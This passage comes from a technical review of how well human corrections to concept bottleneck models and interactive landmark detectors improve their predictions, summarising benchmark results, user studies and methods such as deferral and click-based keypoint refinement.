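The energy-based model gets worse for a different reason. Before any correction, it predicts the type directly from the image. After a correction, it predicts from its concepts, most of which are uncorrected and may be wrong. Accuracy falls from 86.9% to 83.4% after a single correction, and reaches 93.7% only when every concept is right. The links between concepts evidently didn't fix enough of the other concepts after that first correction.

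The rare-type results average only four training runs. The benchmark's main test averages ten, and in it the two types are equally common and no single feature decides the type. The pattern there is similar, but the gains are smaller. Allowing at most one perfect correction raised the standard model from 84.5% to 91.8%, above the 88% of an ordinary network, while the simulated expert raised it to 88.6%. ProbCBM rose from 86.8% to 87.2%, and the energy-based model fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

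A corrector's average accuracy was a poor guide to how much its corrections helped. In the main test, a language model that looked at the pictures also gave the right value for about 80% of concepts, but with its corrections the standard model scored 83.9%, slightly worse than with none. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees. It did no better than chance on that concept, which was also where the classifier most often needed help. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced its answers about knees with the simulated expert's, the score rose to 88.5%. When they gave the expert the language model's answers about knees, the score was only 84.0%.

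### When the label predictor is at fault

A correction can reach the label predictor intact and still have no effect because the predictor gives the feature too little weight. Developers sometimes limit a predictor's weights so that they agree with expert opinion. Skirzyński and colleagues imitated this by forbidding a negative weight on knees, which set the weight to zero. In the main test, the restricted model did better than the unrestricted one before corrections, since it no longer relied on a feature that its detector couldn't recognise. But when the researchers corrected every concept, the restricted model gained only 1 to 2 points, while the unrestricted model gained about 8. A developer who compared accuracy only before corrections would therefore choose the model that benefits less from them.

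The predictor may also combine correct features by the wrong rule. The benchmark's second task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once, and a grid is valid only if all 27 are true. The model passes a grid to a person when it isn't confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target.

The standard model's label predictor adds up weighted evidence, so a few broken rules are outweighed by more than twenty satisfied ones. Even with every concept correct, it gave grids with two broken rules an 89% chance of being valid. About 42% of the grids it had passed to a person stayed unresolved after all 27 concepts had been verified. Checking up to three concepts on each of these grids raised the share of work saved from 79.8% to 81.9%, while checking all of them reduced it to 74.5%, though results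 varied widely between runs. More checking can't fix this problem, so it would be better to write the known rule into the label predictor or let the person overrule the answer.

### Practising corrections during training

Instead of hoping that a finished model responds well, researchers can simulate corrections while they train it. A common method replaces each predicted concept with its true value at random, with a fixed probability p, and then computes the error in the answer:

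c̃ₖ = the true value cₖ with probability p, otherwise the prediction ĉₖ

loss = L_Y(h(c̃), y) + λ L_C(ĉ, c)

The label predictor then learns from the same mixture of predicted and corrected values that it will receive in use. In the red-wings example with p = 0.25, a quarter of the photographs of A would have the value 1 during training. The cut-off at 0.75 would misclassify all of these, so training would push the model to distinguish the species by something that correction does not remove.

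The concept embedding model in the robot benchmark trained this way, with a probability of 25%. Skirzyński and colleagues credit this training for the model's steady improvement in the table, even on concepts its detector couldn't recognise. But the training didn't remove leakage, and the model still lost some information each time an answer was entered. In the main test, re-entering the model's own answers lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points on the robots affected, while entering true answers raised it by 18.0.

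Practice also covers only the kind of images used in training. A camera in a different hospital may produce darker or noisier pictures, and people are most likely to step in when such pictures confuse the model. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) shows that concept embedding models respond very little to corrections on images unlike those used in training. A correction changes the concept's value, but the model still computes the embedding partly from the image. If the image is unfamiliar, the embedding may contain poor information that the user cannot override.

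To test this, they mixed each input with random noise:

x̃ = (1 − θ) x + θ ε

where ε is the noise and θ sets its share, from 0 to 1. They then corrected wrong concepts at random and measured how far the answers improved.

Their own model stores two typical embeddings for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction inserts the stored embedding, which does not depend on the current image. An extra training term moves the embeddings computed from images closer to the stored ones, so that the label predictor learns from inputs similar to those it receives after a correction. At zero weight on this term, the model behaves like an ordinary concept embedding model, and it becomes more like a plain concept bottleneck as the weight grows.

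On clean photographs of faces, this model and the ordinary embedding model both scored 64.5%, while two plain concept models scored 49.8% and 51.0%. De Santis and colleagues report that on noisy inputs this model responds to corrections about as well as a plain concept model. Random noise is a crude substitute for images from a new hospital or camera, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. The design fixes the specific fault because nothing from the unfamiliar image remains in a corrected concept.

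### Making an ordinary network correctable

Most classifiers in use have no named concepts. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to correct these classifiers using a small set of examples with concept labels. The original training set doesn't need concept labels, and the network's structure stays the same.

The method cuts the network at one of its layers, so that z = g(x) is a list of activations and h(z) is the answer. It then takes three steps:

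1. Train a *probe*, q, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations.
2. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, search for new activations z′ that the probe reads as c′ and that lie close to the original z.
3. Compute the new answer, h(z′).

The second step minimises

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where d is the distance between the old and new activations. A large λ makes the new activations agree closely with the user, and a small one keeps them close to what the network computed from the image.

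A correction can change a probe's score as intended and still leave the network's answer unchanged. Suppose the network has two activations, z = (1, −2), and the probe's score for a concept is 3z₁ + 4z₂. The score is −5, which means "almost certainly absent". The user says that the concept is present, which calls for a score of +5. The nearest point with that score is z′ = (2.2, −0.4). Now suppose the network's answer depends on 4z₁ − 3z₂, which is 10 both before and after the correction. The correction has no effect because the rest of the network doesn't use the concept that the probe found in the activations.

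Fine-tuning addresses this by training the network further so that corrections have more effect. The researchers first define *intervenability*, the average reduction in the answer's error that corrections bring about:

average of [L_Y(h(g(x)), y) − L_Y(h(z′), y)]

They then adjust the network to minimise

(1 − β) L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + β L_Y(h(z′), y)

The first term preserves accuracy without corrections, and the second rewards accuracy after them. The main case studied is β = 1, where only h changes. The activations stay the same, so the probe remains valid and other programs can keep using them.

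In tests, fine-tuning made simulated corrections considerably more effective and often gave more realistic probabilities. On chest X-rays, where the concepts were findings from radiologists' reports, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. The method also worked when an image-and-text model supplied the concept labels.

A doctor could overrule the network's diagnosis directly, but the researchers point out that the doctor may not know how the findings combine to produce it. A correction to a finding, however, reaches the network only through the probe. If the probe has learned to recognise something that merely accompanies a finding such as a fracture, the search will edit that instead.

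### The arithmetic of gain and harm

Few papers report separately how many wrong answers a correction fixes and how many right ones it makes wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does so for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Its model compares the concepts it finds in a photograph with those it associates with each class name, and picks the class that matches best.

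Without help, the model classified 81.74% of the 50,000 test photographs correctly, getting 40,869 right and 9,131 wrong. Mildly increasing the values of the concepts labelled as present fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers (3,751 photographs) but made 2.67% of the right answers wrong (1,091 photographs). The net gain of 2,660 photographs raised accuracy to 87.06%.

The other results come from stronger versions of the same change, and from replacing all the concept values with the labels.

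| Change to the concept values | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild increase | 3,751 | 1,091 | +2,660 | 87.06% |
| Twice as large | 4,662 | 3,188 | +1,474 | 84.69% |
| Four times as large | 4,822 | 7,062 | −2,240 | 77.26% |
| All values replaced by labels | 4,174 | 20,336 | −16,162 | 49.41% |

In general, if a model has accuracy a, and a correction fixes a share r of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, the correction helps only when

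r (1 − a) > s a, or equivalently a < r / (r + s)

For the mild increase, the limit is 0.4108 / (0.4108 + 0.0267), or 93.9%. A correction with the same two rates would do more harm than good in a model more accurate than that. For the strongest increase, the limit is 75.3%, which this model's accuracy exceeds.

Replacing all the values did the most harm partly because it discarded how strongly each concept appeared, and partly because the labels were incomplete. The labels came from an automatic object detector, and any concept it hadn't looked for counted as absent. When people checked a sample of concepts that the detector hadn't looked for but the model had rated highly, they judged 72.9% of them to be present, which means many of the corrections were false.

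The gain from the mild increase may also be overstated. The detector searched each photograph only for concepts on the list for its true class, so the labels contain a hint about the answer. The researchers measured the effect of such a hint in a separate test by deleting every concept that wasn't on the true class's list. This raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46% without correcting a single feature. A person who doesn't know the class couldn't supply this hint, so they would probably achieve less than the 5.3-point gain.

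## What happened when people corrected the features themselves

To correct a concept model, a person has to notice that a concept is wrong, know its true value and take the trouble to change it. The largest test of whether people do this is a pair of studies by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species.

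Each participant classified ten items and received one of four levels of support. One group worked alone, and a second saw only the label the model predicted. A third group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, shown as blue or grey boxes. The fourth group could click a box to switch that concept on or off and see whether the model's label changed. Participants in every group gave the final answer themselves and did not find out whether it was right.

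The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a white throat and a striped chest. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. They removed the senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. For the birds, they used only photographs that showed all six features, and they checked the concept labels by hand because CUB's labels describe the species rather than the individual bird.

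| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, about the same as people working with it. On emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did significantly better than people working alone. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either study.

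The last two rows give the cleanest test of intervention, because those groups differed only in whether the boxes responded to clicks. Being able to change the concepts made no difference on emails and added one percentage point on birds. Each group had only about 90 people, which is too few to rule out a small benefit.

Seeing the concepts may have mattered more than changing them. On emails that the model misclassified, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. But the whole pool contained only six misclassified emails and four misclassified birds, so these results rest on very few items.

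The bird study also lost 196 of its 551 participants, who failed a check that they were reading the instructions. Of those, 130 were in the unaided group. The researchers then stopped assigning people at random and filled the depleted groups directly. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 people, who had been assigned at random.

### Which concepts people changed

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the bird study they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and in the email study 22% and 9%. They could evidently spot some of the model's mistakes, but they left most of its mistakes uncorrected.

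Even if people rarely change correct concepts, they can introduce many errors, because most concepts are correct to begin with. Suppose 10 of the 60 concept values a participant sees are wrong. The participant would fix about three and spoil two or three at the rates for birds, and fix about two and spoil four or five at the rates for emails. Some of the changes participants made were probably experiments, since the instructions invited them to explore how the label responded. A spoiled concept also did no harm if the participant ignored the new label.

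The email concepts were also harder to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the 9% may have been reasonable disagreements with the dataset.

Correcting the email concepts could have improved accuracy only slightly anyway. On 1,000 test emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time using its own concept predictions and 93% using the dataset's concept labels. The encoder found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment, a mistake a person could easily correct, but such requests were rare and the label predictor was almost as accurate without them. The studies contained a higher share of misclassified emails, so their participants may have had somewhat more room to improve.

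### The third who never intervened

About a third of the people who could change concepts never changed any: 31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study. Simulated corrections do not account for this.

Participants who intervened on the bird photographs seem to have benefited. Participants were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of the others. Excluding those who never intervened raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which was barely significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). On emails, accuracy was 82% with an intervention and 83% without.

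Participants chose whether to intervene, which confounds these comparisons. Someone who clicks on "striped chest" has probably looked closely at the chest, and looking closely may improve the answer whether or not the model recomputes anything. The statistical analysis accounted for some people being better at the task and some photographs being easier, but it could not account for a person paying more attention to some photographs than to others.

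Leaving out the non-users creates a similar bias. Suppose a third of the people in every group are careless and score 75%, while the rest score 85%. Every group then averages about 82%. If the careless people in one group never click, and the researchers remove them from that group only, its average rises to 85% even if clicking is useless.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because excluding the non-users in the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. The reply is partly convincing, but paying attention may help less with emails, where the concepts are vague. Excluding the non-users also improved the email results somewhat, raising the odds of a right answer among people who could change concepts from 1.65 to 2.04 times the unaided group's odds. Their lead over the label-only group grew too, but remained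 far from statistically significant.

Changing concepts may also have made people slightly more sceptical of the model. In both studies, participants who had intervened were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This comparison also leaves out the non-users.

### Blackjack and skin lesions

Furby and colleagues, at Cardiff University and IBM, had earlier tested concept models on two groups of people. A group of 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, and 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin lesions from photographs.

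The blackjack model took a picture of the cards as input, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card, and suggested a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide. One version of the model chose the correct move 98.9% of the time. The other, trained on packs with differently drawn aces and sevens, did so only 81.3% of the time.

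They divided the players into eight groups of 13, four for each model. In each set of four, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw the concepts, and one could change the concepts with sliders. The last group had sliders and heat maps showing which parts of the picture the model had relied on. The table leaves out the groups with heat maps.

| What the players had | Correct moves with the accurate model | Correct moves with the less accurate model |
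|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders, but never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |

The players who used the sliders had the best results of any group with the less accurate model and the worst with the accurate one. Neither pattern is reliable, because the last two rows split a single group of 13 people according to their own choices, and the researchers found no significant benefit from intervening. However, showing the concepts significantly improved results compared with showing only the suggested move.

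Only 83 of the players' 243 changes counted as corrections, which the researchers defined as moving a slider once, to a position close to "present" or "absent". The rest looked like experiments to see what the model would do, and players reversed 60 changes altogether. The accurate model's concepts were right 99.8% of the time, so nearly any change that a player left in place would have made them less accurate.

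The 12 skin specialists each judged ten images as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Their model predicted 22 concepts that dermatologists use, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images in the study. All the specialists had sliders, and half also had heat maps.

In the diagnosis task, seven people made 93 changes to the concepts, and two of them made nearly 60 of those. The changes generally kept the concepts as accurate or made them more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. In blackjack, 29 of the 243 changes altered the suggested move. With the less accurate blackjack model, the changes improved the concepts, and the suggested moves stayed as good or got better.

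Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often gave little weight to the concepts that people chose to change. A dermatologist may correct the feature they consider most important, while the label predictor depends mainly on others. Simulated corrections hide this mismatch when they are selected using the model's weights or uncertainties. In these studies, users chose which concepts to correct.

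The specialists' own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time among those who intervened and 78.0% among those who did not. Both figures are higher than the model's 70%, but every specialist had the model's help and might have done just as well without it. Bogani and colleagues point out that separating the effects would have required a group with no model, a group with only the label and a group with fixed concepts. The blackjack study had the last two but no proper unaided group. Its players played one game without the model, but always as their first game, when they had had the least practice.

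On images where the specialists intervened, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. The first figure is closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%, so the researchers infer that intervening helped people trust the model the right amount. But specialists probably intervened most often when they already disagreed with the model, and that alone would produce the same gap.

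People used the sliders even less than in the later studies. Of the 52 players who had them, 29 never moved one, and neither did five of the 12 specialists. Players also made fewer changes as the games went on, except when a concept was wrong. They kept making about two changes in those cases, which suggests that they had finished exploring and were using the sliders for corrections.

Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a better outcome, in which people edited the concept values in a program that recommends documents. Their edits improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20–47%. People probably know their own interests better than any program does, whereas most participants in the sparrow study had no special knowledge of sparrows.

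### Choosing where a classifier looks

Users can also correct which parts of a picture a model relies on, without naming any features. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, tested this with a bird classifier that compares a photograph with similar training photographs, patch by patch. Their interface, CHM-Corr++, divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches. The user selects the patches to compare, and the classifier predicts the species again. In one example, the classifier mistakes a cardinal for a summer tanager when it compares only the body, but identifies it correctly once the user adds the beak.

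Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject the classifier's original answer. That answer was wrong half the time, so guessing would score 50%. For 560 decisions, users saw a fixed explanation made up of matching patches from five training photographs. For the other 840, they could also change the selected patches, and did so about twice per photograph.

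Accuracy was 72.7% with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one, not a significant difference. With the interactive version, users recognised right answers about 87% of the time but rejected wrong ones only 59% of the time, slightly less often than with the fixed explanation. The study had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped.

How the classifier responded to an edit may explain part of the result. Users rejected its original wrong answer 65.4% of the time when the edit changed it to the right species, but only 52.6% of the time when the answer stayed the same. They seem to have treated a stable answer as reliable, but a classifier can make the same mistake whichever patches it compares. Another possible explanation is that the photographs with stable wrong answers were harder.

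Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why editing didn't help. The birds were mostly large and central, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image, and it was often too weak to identify the right species even from well-chosen patches.

### Asking only when the person is likely to be right

Wrong corrections can undo much of the benefit of right ones, as the simulated expert in the robot benchmark showed. The harm also depends on how the model learned its concepts. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even slightly inaccurate corrections made models trained on noisy labels lose noticeably more accuracy.

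Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw on *learning to defer*, a field in which a model learns to pass a case to a person only when that person is more likely than the model to be right. They apply this idea to each concept separately and to the final label.

Each prediction has a cost, and λ is the price of asking a person:

| Who answers | Cost if right | Cost if wrong |
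|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 |
| Person | λ | 1 + λ |

Asking a person is worthwhile on average when the person's chance of error plus λ, the penalty for asking, is smaller than the model's chance of error. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a striped chest. If the person is wrong about 20% of such pictures, asking is worthwhile as long as λ is below 0.1. If the person is wrong about 40% of them, asking isn't worthwhile even when λ is zero.

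To learn this rule, the network for each concept gets one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible values of the concept. Training minimises the following loss for each concept and for the label:

Ψ(true value) + (1 − λ) × [person right] × Ψ(defer) + λ × [person wrong] × Σ Ψ(k)

Ψ is larger when the network gives an output a lower probability, so minimising it makes that output more likely. The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every possible value k. The first term trains the network to give the right answer. The second makes it more likely to defer on examples the person got right, and the third makes it less likely to defer on examples the person got wrong. The researchers prove that minimising this loss also minimises the costs in the table, provided that the networks for different concepts and for the label share no settings.

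In use, the person answers only the concepts that the model defers. The label predictor receives these answers along with the model's own predictions, and can defer the label too. For one photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts. The person's answers were not all correct, but they changed the predicted species from a wrong one to the right one.

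In these experiments, the researchers took the answers to the model's questions from datasets or generated them, rather than asking people live. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they used class labels from real annotators and assumed that people would always answer concept questions correctly. They also tested restricted versions of the model and an ordinary network that could defer the class prediction to a person. The results below are for λ = 0, which puts no penalty on asking.

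| What the model could ask about | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Class only | 91.9% |
| Concepts and class | 98.4% |
| Class only, ordinary network | 94.7% |

The version that could request human input on both the concepts and the class still predicted the class itself in about 82% of cases. As the penalty for requesting input (λ) rose, it made fewer requests, and at λ = 0.5 its accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as a concept model that never requests input. The concepts in this dataset can't distinguish a deer from a cat, so even perfect answers about concepts were not enough to classify every photograph, whereas a person could name the animal directly.

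The result for CUB was different. The researchers generated the concept answers from the annotators' recorded uncertainty, so some were wrong, and assumed that the person always knew the species. Once the penalty for asking was substantial, a model that could defer both concepts and species to the person did about as well as one that could defer only the species, so the unreliable concept answers brought no advantage.

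The method learns when to trust a particular person, so its training set must include that person's own answers. A hospital would need new data for each doctor or have to treat all its doctors as equally reliable. Such methods usually choose between the model and the person, but *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) can also combine the two.

### Correcting a concept or overriding the label

None of these experiments tests whether correcting concepts works better than overriding the label. In the email and bird studies, everyone with access to the model could override its label, and some could also change its concepts. The comparison between fixed and changeable concepts therefore measures what changing concepts adds when people can already override the label, and it found no significant gain. A direct test would let one group correct only the concepts, with the model's new label taken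 as their answer, and let another group change only the label.

The CIFAR-10 results come closest to such a test, with 90.7% for questions about concepts and 91.9% for questions about the class. But the answers did not come from people choosing between the two, and the experiment applied the same penalty for asking either kind of question. Pugnana and colleagues expect people to find concepts easier to supply than labels, which would favour asking about concepts, but they leave that for future work.

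None of the studies with people used time as a measure of success either, so they can't show whether checking six concepts is worth the effort when a person could correct the output with one click on the other label.

The tasks also made it unusually easy to override the model's answer. When there are only two species of sparrow to choose from, anyone who decides that the model is wrong knows the right answer. A person choosing among 200 species may reject the model's answer without knowing the right one, so correcting features should be more useful there. Bogani and colleagues list tasks with more than two classes as a gap in their work, and note that such tasks usually need more concepts, which would give users more to check.

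## Moving one landmark on an X-ray so that the others follow

Researchers have directly compared intervention with manual repair for *landmarks*, which are points that a model marks on an image, each with a fixed anatomical meaning. Orthodontists, for example, use landmarks on the neck vertebrae to judge how much a child will still grow.

*Morphology-Aware Interactive Keypoint Estimation* (Kim, Kim et al., 2022) trains a network to mark 13 landmarks on the neck vertebrae in X-rays of the head. In one X-ray, the first prediction misses the top vertebra, which makes the whole prediction wrong. Repairing it by hand would take as much work as marking the X-ray from scratch. Instead, the user moves one landmark to its correct place, the network recomputes its prediction, and the other 12 move up too. The intermediate value that the user corrects here is part of the output itself.

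### How a click reaches the far end of the spine

The program turns each correction into a picture that the network can process alongside the X-ray. It keeps one map per landmark. If the user moves landmark n to the position (xₙ, yₙ), the value of that landmark's map at pixel (i, j) becomes

Uₙ(i, j) = exp(−[(i − xₙ)² + (j − yₙ)²] / 2σ²)

The network receives the user's click as a Gaussian heatmap, a bright spot whose width depends on σ. The heatmap's value is 1 at the click, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ. Each landmark has its own map, which is zero everywhere if the user hasn't moved that landmark. The network therefore receives both which landmark the user moved and its new position.

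A small extra layer combines these maps with the X-ray and the previous prediction, and passes the result to an existing image network. Kim and colleagues started from BRS, f-BRS and RITM, three methods for outlining objects with clicks, and found that this alone wasn't enough, because a correction moved only the landmarks near it. When a user outlines an object, the pixels that need to change are mostly next to the click, but a misplaced vertebra at the top of an X-ray may mean that landmarks at the bottom are wrong too.

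Their solution was a *gating network*. Partway through its computation, an image network holds a stack of maps called channels, each showing where some learned pattern appears in the picture. The gating network takes the largest value in each channel, wherever in the image it occurs, and computes a set of weights between 0 and 1 from these values and the user's correction. It then multiplies each channel of a later stack by its weight:

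new channel k = Aₖ × old channel k

If a correction raises Aₖ from 0.2 to 0.8, channel k becomes four times as strong across the whole image, even far from the click. The last layers turn the reweighted channels into one heatmap per landmark, and the program reads each landmark's position from the peak of its heatmap. Finally, the program puts the user's point back exactly where the user placed it.

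A single weight for a whole channel can't strengthen a pattern at one vertebra and weaken it at another. *Attend-and-Refine* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds *cross-attention*, in which each position in the image draws separately on the information from the correction, using more of it where it is relevant.

### Learning which distances stay the same

Vertebrae have similar shapes in different people, so one corner is a good guide to where the next should be. The 2022 network learns this from an extra term in its training loss:

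L = L_g + λ_t (L_d + λ_m L_a)

L_g measures the error in the heatmaps. L_d adds up the errors in the distances between pairs of landmarks, and L_a does the same for the angles formed by groups of three. The two λs are weights. If two corners are 40 pixels apart and the network places them 55 apart, that pair adds 15 to L_d.

Thirteen landmarks form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Many of those distances and angles vary widely between patients, so Kim and colleagues used only the ones with the smallest standard deviations in their data. The loss teaches the network to produce arrangements that look like vertebrae during training, and is not computed when a doctor uses the system. The network may therefore do worse on a patient with unusually shaped vertebrae, where the usual distances are wrong.

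The network also has to be trained to use corrections. For each training image, the program randomly chooses how many landmarks to correct, with larger numbers exponentially less likely, then picks that many at random and supplies their true positions. In the 2025 version, an eighth of the training cases have no correction and half have exactly one.

### Counting clicks and failures

The tests measure accuracy by the average distance between the predicted and true landmarks in an image. Two further measures show how much correcting it takes to reach a target:

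- The *number of clicks* is the average number of corrections needed to bring an image's error down to the target. Each image has a maximum number of clicks, and an image that never reaches the target counts as having used the maximum.
- The *failure rate* is the share of images that still miss the target after the maximum number of clicks.

Suppose the maximum is five clicks, and of three X-rays, one needs none, one needs two and one still misses the target after five. The mean number of clicks is (0 + 2 + 5) / 3, or about 2.3, and the failure rate is 33%.

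Kim and colleagues tested their network on 5,135 neck X-rays with 13 landmarks each and on 128 spine X-rays from the public AASCE dataset with 68 landmarks each. The target was 3 pixels within at most five clicks for the neck X-rays, and 20 pixels within at most ten clicks for the spine X-rays.

| Method | Neck: failure rate | Neck: clicks | Spine: failure rate | Spine: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
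| BRS, adapted | 9.72% | 3.18 | 11.72% | 3.02 |
| f-BRS, adapted | 9.80% | 2.99 | 52.34% | 7.36 |
| RITM, adapted | 10.69% | 3.12 | 13.28% | 3.56 |
| Kim and colleagues (2022) | 4.48% | 2.32 | 6.25% | 2.46 |

On both sets, the new network failed about half as often as the best adapted method. BRS and f-BRS normally run an extra optimisation after each click, but Kim and colleagues left this step out because it made the landmarks less accurate.

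The system is useful mainly for correcting a small number of bad predictions, which the average click counts don't show. The 6.25% failure rate on the spine X-rays corresponds to eight images, which took 80 of the roughly 315 clicks in the test. The other 120 images needed just under two clicks each on average. On the neck X-rays, the network needed an average of 0.13 clicks to reach a looser target of 6 pixels, so at least 87% of those images needed no correction.

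Removing parts of the network shows what each contributes. These are results for the neck X-rays:

| Gating network | Loss on distances and angles | Failure rate | Clicks to reach 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.09% | 1.46 |
| Yes | No | 5.88% | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 6.33% | 1.03 |
| Yes | Yes | 4.48% | 0.86 |

Either addition alone brings most of the improvement, so their effects partly overlap. The choice of distances and angles also matters. When the loss used the relationships that varied most between patients, the network needed 1.04 clicks, slightly more than without the loss. On the spine X-rays, the failure rate was 12.5% without the loss and between 6.25% and 9.38% with it, depending on how many relationships the loss included, but the gap between those two lower rates is only four images.

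### The same prediction, corrected by hand

The most useful test for comparing intervention with post-hoc correction starts from one set of predictions for the spine X-rays and repairs them in two ways. In *manual revision*, each correction moves one landmark and nothing else. In *model revision*, the network recomputes the others after each correction. The code page for *Morphology-Aware Interactive Keypoint Estimation* (2022) gives the average error, in pixels, after each correction:

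| Corrections | Manual revision | Model revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.58 | 58.58 |
| 1 | 55.85 | 35.39 |
| 2 | 53.33 | 29.35 |
| 3 | 50.90 | 24.02 |
| 4 | 48.55 | 21.06 |
| 5 | 47.03 | 17.67 |

One correction with recomputation left less error than five without it. Matching it without recomputation would take at least 13 corrections, because each one fixes the worst remaining landmark and so removes less error than the one before. In the first correction, the user's move of the worst landmark lowered the average error by 2.73 pixels, and the network's recomputation of the other 67 lowered it by a further 20.46.

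This is much stronger evidence for intervention than the form-filling experiment, where propagation saved about one action in ten records. A spine X-ray has 68 landmarks that tend to go wrong together, whereas a contact record often has only one wrong field. But the advantage depends heavily on the images, as the 2025 version showed by repeating the comparison on four sets of X-rays with one correction per image. Recomputation removed 30% of the error that manual revision had left on whole spines, 44% on lower backs seen from the front and 22% on lower backs seen from the side. On neck X-rays it removed less than 2%, since most of the predictions were already accurate. Recomputing with adapted versions of BRS and f-BRS made the error there about a fifth larger, so a user would have done better to move only the one landmark.

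On whole-spine X-rays, cross-attention reduced the number of failures from eight images to five and the average number of clicks from 2.46 to 1.94. Some of that improvement comes from better first predictions rather than better use of corrections. More than half of the lower-back X-rays still missed a 6-pixel target after five clicks.

If the typical errors are predictable, a program can also make the first corrections. *Bones Can't Be Triangles* describes KeyBot, a second model trained on simulated errors to find and correct common mistakes in vertebra landmarks before a user has to.

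### Joints in photographs of people

*Neural Interactive Keypoint Detection* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to photographs of people, where the landmarks are 17 points such as elbows, knees and eyes. Its system, Click-Pose, builds on ED-Pose, a model that refines the positions of these points layer by layer. In principle, a user could insert a corrected position and run those layers again.

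In practice, the layers performed poorly when given positions they hadn't produced themselves. When the researchers shifted the joints by small random amounts, average precision (a score out of 100 for how well the predicted joints match the annotated ones) fell from 71.6 to 11.8. The model stores a description of each joint along with its position, and changing only the position leaves the two mismatched. It also computes each joint partly from the others, so one unexpected position can disturb the rest.

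Yang and colleagues therefore trained the model to restore correct poses that they had damaged by displacing some joints and swapping the left and right labels on others. They left a few joints untouched so that the model learned to use correct positions to fix the wrong ones. They also simulated clicks during training by replacing some predicted joints with the true ones and running the refinement layers again.

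The manual baseline is ViTPose, a larger and more accurate model whose output users correct joint by joint. The table gives the average number of simulated clicks per person needed to reach a precision of 95, and the time ten real users took per person.

| Images | ViTPose, clicks | Click-Pose, clicks | ViTPose, seconds | Click-Pose, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (COCO) | 2.87 | 1.97 | 52 | 14 |
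| Artworks (Human-Art) | 10.13 | 6.45 | 132 | 23 |

Marking every joint by hand took 230 seconds per person on the photographs and 250 on the artworks. As with the contact forms, starting from any model's prediction saved the most time.

The time savings are much larger than the savings in clicks, probably because the users worked on only ten images, chosen because automatic methods did poorly on them. The timing results also don't include the accuracy of the finished poses, so users of one system may have accepted less accurate poses than users of the other.

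On ordinary photographs, most of the improvement came from the corrected joint itself. One correction per person raised Click-Pose's precision from 73.0 to 83.2, and recomputing the other joints accounted for only 1.8 of those 10.2 points. Recomputation helped more on the artworks, which the model hadn't seen in training. Yang and colleagues attribute 13.4 points to it there after three corrections. This fits the X-ray results, since recomputation helps more when a model makes many related mistakes.

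The design doesn't carry over to every kind of landmark. When Kim and colleagues tested Click-Pose on spine X-rays for their 2025 paper, recomputing after one correction lowered the average error only from 62.64 to 62.63.

### Carrying a correction through a video

In a video, the same elbow may be wrong in dozens of consecutive frames, and Click-Pose corrects each frame separately. *IMPose* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a point tracker to estimate where a corrected joint has moved in later frames. Trackers drift when a limb blurs or passes behind something, so IMPose's pose model starts from this estimate and refines it using the new frame. A record of each person's past poses helps keep the correction attached to the right person.

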